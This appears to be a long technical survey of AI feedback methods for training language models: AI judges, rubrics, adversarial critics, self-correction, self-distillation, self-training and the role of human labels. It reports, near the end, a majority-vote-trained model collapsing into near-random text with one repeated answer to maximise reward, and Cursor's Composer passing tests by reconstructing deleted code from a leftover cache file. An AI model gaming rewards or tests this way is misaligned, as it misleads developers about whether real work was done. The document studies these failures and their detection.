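The starting model gave harmless answers 64% of the time. On the first two tasks, the differences between the model trained on AI labels and the one trained on human labels were within the margin of error, and people who compared the two directly had no clear preference. Both trained models wrote longer answers than the starting model, which may have impressed the raters, but they were still rated better than it when the researchers corrected for length.

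Training also worked with a small judge. The smallest PaLM 2 model's verdicts on summaries matched human preferences only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large model. Yet people preferred the summaries of the model trained on the small judge's verdicts to the starting model's 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with the large judge. This fits the earlier theory that noise in a verifier slows learning without reversing it, as long as the verdicts are better than chance.

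Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the small judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gave 7 and 8 equal probability and ruled out the rest, the average was 7.5, which became 0.44 on the −1 to 1 scale used in training. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, and to those of the model trained with a reward model based on the small judge's labels 60% of the time.

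One likely reason is that a reward model learns from the starting model's answers and becomes less reliable as training changes how the model answers. A judge that scores answers directly avoids this problem but has to run on every answer during training. For helpful dialogue, the same model was both the judge and the starting model, and people still preferred the trained version 66% of the time.

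Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked whether developers benefit from using a strong model's judgments when they could train on its answers instead. At the time, many open models were trained first to imitate GPT-3.5 and then on preferences from GPT-4. When Sharma and colleagues repeated this two-stage training with several families of open models, the preference stage usually raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model by more than 10 percentage points.

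Then they had GPT-4 write the answers too. Imitating GPT-4 without a preference stage did as well as the two-stage recipe or better for every model they tested. Adding GPT-4's preferences on top of GPT-4's answers brought little or nothing. They got the same pattern with Claude. This happened even though the model that supplied the preferences also scored the final test, which should have favoured training on its preferences.

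A toy problem with 100 possible answers illustrates a possible cause. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training on preferences between pairs of the student's answers improves the student, but it can't reinforce good answers that the student never writes, so the student ends up worse than one that copies the teacher.

The explanation doesn't quite match the main experiments, where one answer in every pair came from the teacher, so the pairs did contain good answers when the teacher was GPT-4. A more likely reason in the GPT-4 case is that the judge nearly always chose GPT-4's answer, so the preferences mostly repeated what the student had already learned by imitation. The choice of student mattered more than whose answers were in the pairs. After training on preferences, Mistral 7B scored 71.1% when the pairs included its own answers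 and 68.5% when they included Llama 7B's instead, while Llama 7B stayed below 48% in both cases.

The third comparison seems to make the judge's ability almost irrelevant. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by any recent standard. They trained it on part of a human preference dataset and let it label the rest. Then they trained larger models on its labels, and others on the human labels for the same pairs. A separate reward model scored the results. For a student with 1.3 billion parameters, the scores were:

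| Source of the labels | Score |
| --- | --- |
| People | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M, trained on human labels | 4.84 |
| OPT-1.3B, trained on human labels | 4.78 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on human labels | 4.91 |
| GPT-4, with instructions only | 4.52 |

The small judge's labels also worked slightly better than human labels for training six larger students. GPT-4 was close to evenly split when it compared the students' answers directly, but this comparison used only 100 prompts.

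### How the three results fit together

The studies compared AI feedback with different things.

| Study | Judge's standard | Alternative to AI labels | Who scored the results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues | Instructions | Human labels | People |
| Sharma and colleagues | Instructions | Imitating the judge's own answers | The judge |
| Tao and Li | Human labels | Human labels | A reward model and GPT-4 |

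Lee and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with Sharma and colleagues', because an AI judge's preferences can be as good as human preferences while both are less useful than a stronger model's answers. A developer who is allowed to train on a strong model's output should probably start with its answers. Preferences become more useful when the student is already about as good as any available teacher, or when people wrote the best available answers in a hurry. Sharma and colleagues suggest that RLHF clearly improves on imitating human writers because those writers may not take the trouble to write the detailed answers they prefer when comparing.

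Unlike a prompted GPT-4, Tao and Li's judge learned from tens of thousands of human labels, so it works much like the reward model in ordinary RLHF. It only had to recognise the patterns in those labels, which is easier than inferring from a short instruction what people want. That is why model size mattered little in their experiment, whereas larger size raised the agreement of Lee and colleagues' prompted judges with people from 63% to 78%. Tao and Li's method therefore still needs human labels, but fewer of them.

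AI labels also did well partly because the human labels they were compared with were flawed. Lee and colleagues' dialogue tasks and Tao and Li's main experiment both used a public Anthropic dataset from 2022, which contains the crowdworkers' labels that had rewarded evasive answers. An AI judge that matches or beats those labels may still fall short of careful experts. Lee and colleagues say that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine and law.

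In Banerjee and colleagues' 2026 tests, human data never gave better results at equal cost but sometimes did with a large budget, which suggests that price now decides many cases. According to Lambert, early studies claimed that AI feedback could fully replace human labels, mainly on chat tasks, while later ones with broader tests got the best results by sending some hard cases to people. He adds that no study has established the right balance of human and AI feedback across all domains.

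### Noise and bias

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy and AI preferences are biased. The difference matters most when a developer can buy more labels, because extra labels average out random noise but not a bias that goes the same way each time.

Suppose each pair contains one better answer, and the worse answer is longer in a fifth of the pairs. A human labeler picks the better answer 70% of the time, regardless of length. An AI judge is biased toward long answers, so it picks the better answer 40% of the time when the worse one is longer and 90% of the time otherwise. The developer collects several independent labels for each pair and takes the majority.

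| Labels per pair | People right | Judge right | Judge right when the worse answer is longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 85% | 35% |
| 11 | 92% | 85% | 25% |
| 25 | 98% | 83% | 15% |

The AI judge is the better choice when each pair gets one label, but people are much more accurate with 11 labels per pair because their mistakes cancel out. Adding votes from the judge only makes the majority more likely to match its usual verdict. With unlimited votes, it would be right on every pair where it is usually right and wrong on all the others, so its accuracy would again be 80%.

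Lee and colleagues similarly found that sampling several lines of reasoning from the judge and averaging its verdicts lowered its agreement with people.

Developers seldom buy 11 human labels for one pair, but they don't need to. A reward model trained on many pairs with one label each averages out much of the random error, because random mistakes follow no pattern that it could learn. This may be how OPT-125M could improve on the labels it came from. Tao and Li report that when it disagreed with the human label, its choice was the better answer nearly half the time. But a preference for length is a pattern, so the reward model learns it, and reinforcement learning then teaches the student to pad its answers.

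Some biases are easy to remove once a developer knows about them. Lee and colleagues' AI judges tended to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers showed them every pair in both orders and averaged the two verdicts. This method doesn't remove length bias, but a developer can build pairs of similar length or test whether the judge still prefers an answer after someone adds a useless paragraph to it.

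The rule of thumb understates how much people share biases. Crowdworkers who all follow the same bad instruction will reward evasive answers no matter how many of them vote, and Sharma and colleagues note that people also tend to prefer longer answers. Models are also inconsistent. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that when annotators first rated two answers separately and then ranked them against each other, the results disagreed for 60% of pairs, whether the annotators were people or AI models.

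### Rubrics

Much of a judge's bias arises because the question "which answer is better?" is so open-ended. A *rubric* replaces it with a list of criteria for one particular prompt. The judge checks each criterion, and the reward is a weighted total. Rubrics spread from late 2024 as a way to bring something like verifiable rewards to tasks without an answer key.

A model usually writes the rubric. The instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) ask for criteria in four categories. Essential criteria cover facts or safety points that an answer must include to be valid. Important ones cover reasoning and completeness, optional ones cover style or extra depth, and pitfalls are common mistakes. The model receives a reference answer to use as a guide, but not as a complete list of what a good answer could contain. In a version that Lambert reproduces, each prompt gets 7 to 20 criteria, with weights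 of 1 to 5 for the first three categories and −1 or −2 for pitfalls.

A short rubric for the question about ibuprofen and warfarin might look like this:

| Criterion | Category | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | Essential | 5 |
| Advises the patient to ask a pharmacist or doctor first | Important | 3 |
| Mentions that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach | Optional | 2 |
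| Claims that taking it with food makes it safe | Pitfall | −2 |

The simplest score is the sum of the weights divided by the highest possible total, here 10. An answer that warns about bleeding and recommends a pharmacist gets 0.8. One that says food makes the combination safe and mentions a pharmacist gets 0.1.

An answer that meets all three positive criteria but says that food makes the combination safe also gets 0.8. The points for mentioning the stomach cancel the penalty for the dangerous claim, so training doesn't favor the safe answer. Making some criteria compulsory fixes this. Lambert gives an example with "hard rules", which an answer must satisfy, alongside softer principles that only affect how good it is.

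Splitting a judgment into separate criteria can make it more reliable because the errors partly cancel. Suppose a judge misjudges each criterion 10% of the time. If answer A meets one criterion that answer B doesn't, A scores higher on it 81% of the time, and most of the remaining cases are ties. If A meets three criteria that B doesn't, its total for those three is higher 98% of the time.

This works only if the errors are independent. A judge that accepts every confidently stated claim will be wrong on all three criteria at once. Splitting also helps more when each criterion is easier to check than overall quality. A judge can check "warns about bleeding" mostly by reading the answer, but judging "explains the risk clearly" is almost as hard as the original task. If the rubric's author doesn't know that food offers no protection, the rubric will omit that pitfall and even a careful judge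 will miss it.

Lambert counts *Rubrics as Rewards* among several studies that report gains in scientific reasoning or factuality. A 2026 survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, describes a more recent finding that combining answer keys for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than either kind of reward alone. It also describes mathematics rubrics that penalise bad reasoning steps that happen to lead to the right answer, which an answer key would miss.

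Long outputs are harder to evaluate. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can list every input on which a program might fail. Where a complete list is possible, as with the facts in a biography, checking every item in every training answer takes substantial resources. The weight given to each check is also hard to justify. For instance, it is unclear whether a program that handles even numbers correctly should get more credit than one that handles primes.

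### Checking only the most likely error

RLAC (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic) avoids both the list of criteria and the weights. An answer meets every criterion exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so a single check would be enough if something could find that criterion.

In this method, a generator writes an answer, such as a short biography. A second language model, the *critic*, names one claim that is probably wrong, and an external check, which Wu and colleagues call the validator, tests that claim. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0; if it is right, the rewards are swapped. Both models train on these rewards, so the critic learns to find the generator's weak points and the generator learns to remove them.

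The critic has to keep improving because errors become rarer as training proceeds. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-8B, an open model, eight-sentence biographies contained about 34 factual claims before training, of which 12 were wrong. A critic that picked claims at random would have found an error 35% of the time. After training, the biographies contained about 27 claims, of which 3 were wrong, so the same critic would have found an error only 11% of the time and most flawed biographies would have earned full reward.

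Wu and colleagues trained on 120 people with Wikipedia pages and tested on 50 others. They compared RLAC with a method that checked every fact and a method that used a general reward model with no checks.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks used in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
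| Every fact checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC did slightly better than full checking with less than a fifth of the checks. Its biographies contained fewer facts in total than the untrained model's, but slightly more correct ones. The reward model gave the worst results of the three methods. On four-sentence biographies, training with it lowered Qwen3-8B's share of correct facts from 69.6% to 65.4%. A smaller Qwen model trained on its scores wrote more correct facts and more wrong ones, as one might expect if the reward model gives higher scores to detail whether or not it is true.

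In these experiments, FactScore, an automatic tool that compares claims with Wikipedia, was both the validator and the scorer of the final results. Some of the improvement may therefore come from claims that FactScore wrongly accepts. This doesn't affect the comparison with full checking much, because that method also trained on FactScore's verdicts. In programming, where the critic proposes a test case and a computer runs it, RLAC scored higher on average than two earlier methods while using 9% of the training data.

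The design is attractive because the critic's opinion never becomes the reward. The validator rejects the critic's false alarms, so they take nothing from the generator, but when the critic misses an error, the generator gets a reward it didn't deserve. The design does need a validator, though. If the critic questioned a claim about food in an answer about warfarin, a drug reference could settle it. If the critic objected that the answer would frighten an anxious patient, the developer would again need a judge or a person to decide.

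## Self-reflection and self-training: one model in both jobs

Unlike RLAC, self-reflection gives the jobs of generator and critic to one model, often with no external check. Improving an answer this way takes three abilities:

- noticing that something is wrong
- locating the error
- repairing it without damaging the rest

A model that can correct an error may still be unable to find it. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) cites an earlier paper titled "LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location". For example, a model might easily fix the false claim that food makes ibuprofen safe to take with warfarin once somebody points to it, yet miss it when asked to check the whole answer.

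Noticing errors also means leaving correct answers alone. Suppose a share h of the first answers are right. Revision turns a share a of the wrong answers into right ones and a share b of the right answers into wrong ones. Then

accuracy after revision = h + (1 − h) × a − h × b

Revision helps only if a/b is greater than h/(1 − h), where a is the rate at which the model repairs wrong answers, b is the rate at which it spoils right ones, and h is the share of first answers that are right. Self-correction therefore becomes harder to justify as the first answers get better. When half are right, the model's repair rate only has to exceed its spoiling rate, but when 90% are right, it has to be more than nine times as high.

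The formula applies whether the revised answer goes to a user or into a training set. But a developer building a training set can discard revisions that fail a check, and needs to run the reflection only while building the set, instead of every time a user asks a question. If training works, the student gives the improved answer without reflecting first.

### Reviewing an answer with nothing new to go on

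Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-correction on the models of the time in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They prompted each model to answer a question, review its answer, and answer again based on the review. They allowed up to two rounds of this. They tested GPT-3.5 on the full test sets and the other models in the table on random samples of 200 questions.

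| Model | Task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K (mathematics) | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K (mathematics) | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K (mathematics) | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Every model became less accurate after reviewing its own answers. GPT-4 started with 191 right answers in mathematics and nine wrong ones, so a review could spoil many more answers than it could fix, and one review left it with 183 right. GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, has a different cause. The wrong options there look fairly plausible, and asking the model to look for problems seems to push it towards picking another option. Llama 2 scored 62% in mathematics before review and 43.5%,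 46.5% or 58.0% after one review, depending on which of three wordings the request used.

Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction on the same tasks. Huang and colleagues point out that those studies used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never revised a right answer. This sets b to zero in the formula. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%.

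Even that gain is weak evidence that reflection helps. Each question has five options, so a model that is told its answer is wrong and guesses at random among the other four, twice if necessary, finds the right one half the time. Such guessing alone would raise GPT-3.5's score to about 88%.

Other gains came from a poor first prompt. On a test of writing under constraints, a published self-correction method raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but its feedback prompt included task instructions that the first prompt had left out. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before any self-correction, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

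They also compared revision with drawing more answers. In their version of an earlier debate method, three copies of GPT-3.5 answered each GSM8K question, then revised their answers over two rounds after reading one another's. The debate used nine responses per question and reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. Taking the most common of nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

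### What reasoning models changed

These results are out of date for current models in at least one respect. In 2024, researchers began using reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves, and reasoning models now review their work as they go. RLVR rewards only the final answer, so it can reinforce any habit of checking that makes right answers more likely. The model still gets no outside help when it reviews an answer, but an external check during training shaped how it does so.

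Users can switch this working off in the Qwen3 models, so tests can measure how much it matters. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B averaged 63.1% on three sets of competition mathematics problems with its thinking mode on and 19.3% with it off.

That gap doesn't measure reflection alone, since the extra text also contains ordinary calculation. The two modes also use different numbers of tokens, because thinking produces answers several times as long. A fair test would spend the same number of tokens on several short answers and take a vote among them. Voting seems unlikely to triple the score, but these figures don't rule it out. Longer reflection isn't always better. Some studies have found that reasoning models repeat themselves needlessly on easy problems, and others that they abandon promising approaches too early.

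### What a second look can add

Whether reflection can work depends largely on what the model has on its second pass that it lacked on its first. For example, the model might wrongly write in its draft that taking ibuprofen with food makes it safe to combine with warfarin.

| Added before the second pass | What this tells the model about the claim |
| --- | --- |
| A request to check the answer | Nothing new |
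| A principle about not endangering patients | That safety claims matter, but not that this one is false |
| A search result containing the drug leaflet | That the claim lacks support or is false |
| A hint that food doesn't prevent the bleeding | What is wrong and how to fix it |
| Nine more answers from the same model | Whether the model usually makes this claim |

Constitutional AI's self-reflection stage, which comes before the preference stage, adds a principle. Bai and colleagues started with a model that they had trained to be helpful but not harmless, and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful answers. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for the purpose (they invented the app's name). The script then continues:

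1. It asks the model to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
2. It asks for a rewrite without the harmful content. The model now advises against hacking and mentions the legal risk.
3. It can repeat the process on the rewrite, drawing a principle at random each time.
4. It pairs the original prompt with the last rewrite and leaves out everything in between.

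Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on these pairs. Responses became less harmful over successive revisions, and the rewrites were less harmful when the model wrote a critique first than when it revised directly.

This works where the mathematics reviews failed because the first answer didn't use everything the model had learned. Training had taught it to comply with requests, but not that hacking is harmless. When Bai and colleagues had large models judge pairs of responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the models picked the better one over 90% of the time on an earlier, easier set. Once the principle specifies what kind of fault to look for, the model can easily find it, and fixing it mostly means declining politely.

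A developer could get a similar effect by putting the principle in the first prompt and removing it before training, much as Kutasov and colleagues did in 2026 with their instructions about ethical reasoning. The critique stage is therefore one of several ways to get better answers than a model gives by default. In Constitutional AI, its main purpose was to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. A model that always complies gives the judge only bad answers to choose between, so it is first trained on the rewrites to produce some good ones.

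### Learning from a hinted version of itself

A newer method gives the model a much stronger hint and trains on the model's resulting probabilities instead of a rewritten answer. The hint is *privileged information*, which *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) defines as any signal that is available during training but not when the model is used. An answer key, an error message or a worked solution would qualify.

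Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, call their version on-policy self-distillation, or OPSD. It is the on-policy distillation described earlier, except that the teacher is the same model with a better prompt:

1. The student writes a solution from the problem alone.
2. A script builds a longer prompt with the problem, a reference solution and a request to solve the problem in the model's own way.
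3. A copy of the starting model processes this prompt followed by the student's solution. It writes nothing, but at each position it gives a probability for every possible next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's.

In one of their sample problems, the student has to find the slope of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. If the student has written "6x" for the derivative and is about to stop, the copy with the reference solution should give "+ 2" a higher probability. This corrects the student at the point of the mistake, whereas a right-or-wrong reward would treat every token in the solution alike.

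OPSD also needs less sampling than reinforcement learning with an answer key (GRPO). Zhao and colleagues drew one response of 1,024 tokens per problem for OPSD, and eight of up to 16,000 tokens each for GRPO. For the smallest model, over half of the GRPO batches soon gave no training signal because all the answers in a group earned the same reward. The table gives average accuracy on three competition sets.

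| Qwen3 model | Before training | GRPO, best checkpoint | OPSD, after 100 steps | OPSD, best checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7B | 37.1% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| 4B | 61.2% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| 8B | 61.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

The smallest model clearly gained from OPSD. For the other two, OPSD beats GRPO only at its best checkpoint, and by less than a point. Still, matching GRPO with so little sampling would be useful if the match were due to the reference solutions.

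They probably weren't. In Zhao and colleagues' setup, the student wrote with thinking mode off while the teacher had it on, so the teacher differed in two ways. Adhinarta and colleagues separated them by changing the solution in the teacher's prompt and switching its thinking mode on or off. These are their results for Qwen3-8B on the same three sets, with the best checkpoint for each column:

| Teacher's thinking mode | Solution in the teacher's prompt | Student, thinking off | Student, thinking on |
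| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | – | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| On | The right one | 33.1% | 65.0% |
| On | One for a different problem | 33.2% | 65.1% |
| On | None | 44.6% | 65.3% |
| Off | The right one | 19.5% | 64.6% |
| Off | None | 20.4% | 64.5% |

Using a solution to a different problem worked as well as using the correct solution, and using no solution worked better. The large gains in the thinking-off column appear only when the teacher was in thinking mode. The students had learned to think at length even with thinking switched off, and many of their answers contained a marker that closes a thinking section, although the prompt had already closed it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference solutions taught this habit more effectively, reaching 50.0% with thinking off.

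Giving the teacher a complete solution makes surprisingly little difference. One likely reason is that the teacher has to continue the student's text, and most tokens in a solution follow from the tokens just before them. The reference solution matters only at the few points where the student chooses an approach or makes a mistake. Adhinarta and colleagues also cite studies in which a teacher given the solution couldn't reliably distinguish the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones.

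The hint can also do harm. A model with the answer in its prompt doesn't need to write "wait" or "perhaps", so a student that imitates it may lose the habit of doubting its own work, and with it the ability to catch mistakes. Adhinarta and colleagues cite several studies that found this effect, which led to shorter working and lower accuracy.

Adhinarta and colleagues also retested a related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). On programming tasks, its teacher's prompt contains a successful attempt by the same student, along with error messages. The original study had trained and tested on the same problems, with some test cases held back. When Adhinarta and colleagues held back whole problems instead, SDPO lowered three models' accuracy on the new problems by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 percentage points, while GRPO raised it by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6. The models did learn the training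 problems with SDPO, at first faster than with GRPO.

Training Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions with SDPO raised its chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7% but lowered its physics score from 59.2% to 46.6%. Training it with GRPO raised its chemistry score to only 68.9% but did not lower its physics score.

Finally, they estimated which change to a model's weights would most improve its performance on unseen math problems, and compared it with the first change each method would make. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two changes point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when they are at least partly opposed. On four Qwen3 models, all 24 versions of OPSD had negative values, between −0.205 and −0.067, while GRPO with thinking off had positive ones. On OLMo, the values were too close to zero to interpret.

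These tests cover two methods and two families of open models, so they don't rule out every use of hints. Adhinarta and colleagues didn't test newer methods that keep the ordinary reward and use the hinted model only to decide how much each token counts.

### Cursor's more limited hints

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, uses hints more narrowly. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the company's coding model, which is built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. Composer's attempts at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a single reward at the end does little to show which step went wrong.

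Suppose Composer calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and carries on successfully. One bad call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. During training, the developers insert a reminder at that turn listing the available tools, which makes the bad call less likely and a valid one more likely. They train the model without the reminder to match these new probabilities, for that turn only. Reinforcement learning continues on the whole attempt. According to Lambert, a judge decides where to put reminders by comparing each attempt with a list of common bugs.

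In this setup, the judge notices and locates the error, and the hinted model only has to repair it. The student can also use the lesson later without the hint, because checking which tools exist helps on every task, while a worked solution to one mathematics problem mostly helps with that problem. This may make Cursor's hints more useful than those in OPSD, but Cursor does not report their effect separately, so the better benchmark results for Composer 2.5 could come from its other changes.

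### Rewarding the most common answer

Hints need a source, such as a reference solution or a list of bugs. Some developers want a model to improve over many rounds without one, using only its own verdicts. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues proposed *self-rewarding* models, which write several answers to each prompt, score them as a judge and train on the resulting preferences. The improved model then does both jobs in the next round. The judge can improve along with the generator, but its biases can also grow. If training makes the model write more in a style it already overrates, the next judge may overrate that style even more.

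A simpler kind of self-reward doesn't need a judge prompt. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each mathematics problem and treated the most common final answer as correct. Answers that matched it got a reward of 1, and the rest got 0. The researchers then ran ordinary reinforcement learning, taking a new vote with the updated model at every step.

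Suppose 12 of the 32 answers are right and no wrong answer appears more than five times. The right answer wins the vote, so the reward is perfect and J is 1. On a harder problem, perhaps 10 are right but 14 give the same wrong answer. The vote then rewards those 14 and none of the right ones, so J is −0.64. In both cases, training makes the most common answer more common. The method can therefore help overall as long as the model's most common answer is right on enough problems.

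Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on each of three problem collections and tested it on other competition problems. Training on the votes helped at first, and at its peak it roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy with each collection. With two of the collections, it worked about as well as training on the true answers.

With DAPO, the hardest collection, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the final level that training on true answers reached, then fell sharply. Accuracy also collapsed after longer training on one of the easier collections.

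As accuracy fell, the reward rose sharply. The model had started to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Since all 32 answers agreed, they all received full reward. A model that solved every problem correctly would receive the same reward, but learning to repeat one answer is much easier, especially when the problems are hard. The penalty for moving away from the starting model was too weak to prevent this. A sudden jump in both the reward and the distance from the starting model is a warning sign that can be detected without labels.

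Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small labelled set. One percent of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to find a nearly optimal stopping point for all the tests.
- They took the votes once, from the starting model, and kept them fixed. Training stayed stable and did about as well.
- They kept only the easiest third of the problems. This prevented the collapse for three passes through the data and brought accuracy close to that of training with true answers on the whole collection. It also worked when they used the size of the majority to decide which problems were easy, so it needed no labels.

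When they trained directly on the 30 problems of one competition, without labels, accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. They suggest that the model soon settled on one answer per problem, which made the rewards in each group identical, so further training no longer changed the model.

### Filtering with three checks and a unanimous vote

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, also gave a model nothing but questions, but had it examine each solution instead of counting final answers. They took questions in mathematics, science and programming from an existing dataset and threw away its answers. The model wrote eight solutions to each question and then put every solution through three checks:

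- **Cycle consistency:** the model reads only the solution, guesses what the question was, and judges whether its guess matches the real question.
- **Factuality:** it looks for errors of fact or logic.
- **Correctness:** it judges whether the solution is right.

Each of the three checks ran five times, and a solution entered the training set only if all 15 verdicts were favourable. Lee and Liang then fine-tuned the starting model once on the accepted solutions.

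Requiring unanimous approval across repeated verdicts can remove a lot of bad data even if each verdict is lenient. For example, if each of 15 verdicts accepts 97% of right solutions and 70% of wrong ones, and the errors are independent, 63% of right solutions pass all 15 but only 0.5% of wrong ones do. However, one model's verdicts will share errors, so three different checks should help more than repeating the same check 15 times.

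Qwen3-4B improved on all six tests:

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 59.3% | 69.3% |
| HMMT (mathematics) | 39.3% | 46.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8% | 60.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (science) | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 45.1% | 49.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 37.5% | 41.9% |

The average gains are 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in programming. (The paper's summary gives figures about twice as large because it adds the two tests in each subject together.)

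Several comparisons suggest that the filter mattered. In programming, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse. In mathematics, a single correctness check, also repeated five times, gave an average gain of 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for all three checks. A strict filter could also leave too little to train on when there were few candidate solutions per question.

Simple Self-Distillation, another 2026 method, improved a model's programming by training it on its own unfiltered output, which seems to conflict with the result here. Sampling settings may explain part of the difference, since some produce better text than the model's defaults.

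The gains for Qwen3-4B are probably slightly overstated. Lee and Liang compared different numbers of solutions and verdicts on the same tests they report, and AIME has only 30 problems, so ten points amount to three problems. The same recipe raised average mathematics scores by 3.2 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 4.6 for the 8-billion one. Strangely, the 8-billion model started with a lower programming score than the 4-billion one, so something other than skill, such as answers that ran past the length limit, may have affected the results.

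Lee and Liang also used the same checks at answer time without any training, sampling up to eight solutions and returning one that passed. This took up to 168 model calls per problem. The trained model needed one call and still did better in five of six comparisons across the three model sizes. They did not test a majority vote over the same number of calls, which was the better way to use extra responses in Huang and colleagues' tests.

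### Why some loops collapse

Lambert says that collapse mostly happens when one model trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output. The majority-vote experiment doesn't quite fit that description, because the vote was a kind of filter. The vote was dangerous because the student could change the verdicts by changing its answers. If the votes are fixed in advance, a model that gives the same answer to every problem gets almost no reward, since the fixed answers differ from problem to problem.

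How much of the response the verifier examines also matters. A majority vote depends only on the final answer, so random text that ends with the expected answer gets full reward. Cycle consistency should catch this failure, because nobody could recover the question from random text. A student could still learn to write convincing solutions with a flaw that all three checks miss, but it would be less likely to discover such a flaw by chance.

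Self-Verified Distillation had little chance to fail in this way. Fine-tuning once on samples from the starting model can only shift the student towards outputs that model already wrote. Reinforcement learning keeps pushing the model towards whatever earns the most reward, and over hundreds of steps the model can arrive at something new. Lee and Liang's results therefore don't show that their checks would keep working over many rounds or as a reward. In Song and colleagues' repeated filtering, the gains had nearly vanished after two or three rounds, which suggests that further rounds might bring little even if nothing collapsed.

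An external check makes collapse less likely, but a model can exploit the check. Cursor created some of Composer's training tasks by deleting a feature from a working program and asking the model to rebuild it, with the program's tests as the reward. In one case, Composer worked out part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. Such shortcuts passed the tests, so Cursor discovered them by monitoring how the model solved its tasks.

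## What human labels still supply

Developers still pay people to label data in cases where a model would be cheaper and more consistent. Whether a model could take over that work depends on what the labels are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three purposes:

- **Extension:** the labeller applies the designers' own judgment to cases they have no time to decide.
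- **Evidence:** the label helps to establish something else, either a fact or what a community thinks.
- **Authority:** the labellers represent the public and have some right to settle the question.

The examples in this table are Coyne's. The last column is what his definitions seem to imply.

| Purpose | Example | What makes a label right | Could an accurate model replace the labeller? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
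| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | The designers would agree with it | Yes, once the designers have decided what they want |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | The dose is correct | Yes, if the developer can measure the model's accuracy |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat the offensive words in a popular song? | The community would agree with it | Partly, between surveys |
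| Authority | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | A representative group decided it fairly | No |

House style is the easiest case to hand over to a model. Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT, whose developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. When hiring contractors, they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. By that test, a labeling model that agreed with them 90% of the time would be an excellent contractor. But someone at the company would still have to choose the style, such as deciding that answers shouldn't sound excited, and decide again when an unforeseen case comes up.

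Whether a drug dose is correct doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A pharmacist's label is useful because pharmacists are usually right about doses, and if a model is right more often, its label is better evidence. The developer can only know this by comparing the model's labels with correct answers from another source, such as a drug reference or a pilot set that pharmacists labelled carefully. People can therefore hand routine labelling to a model well before they can stop checking its labels.

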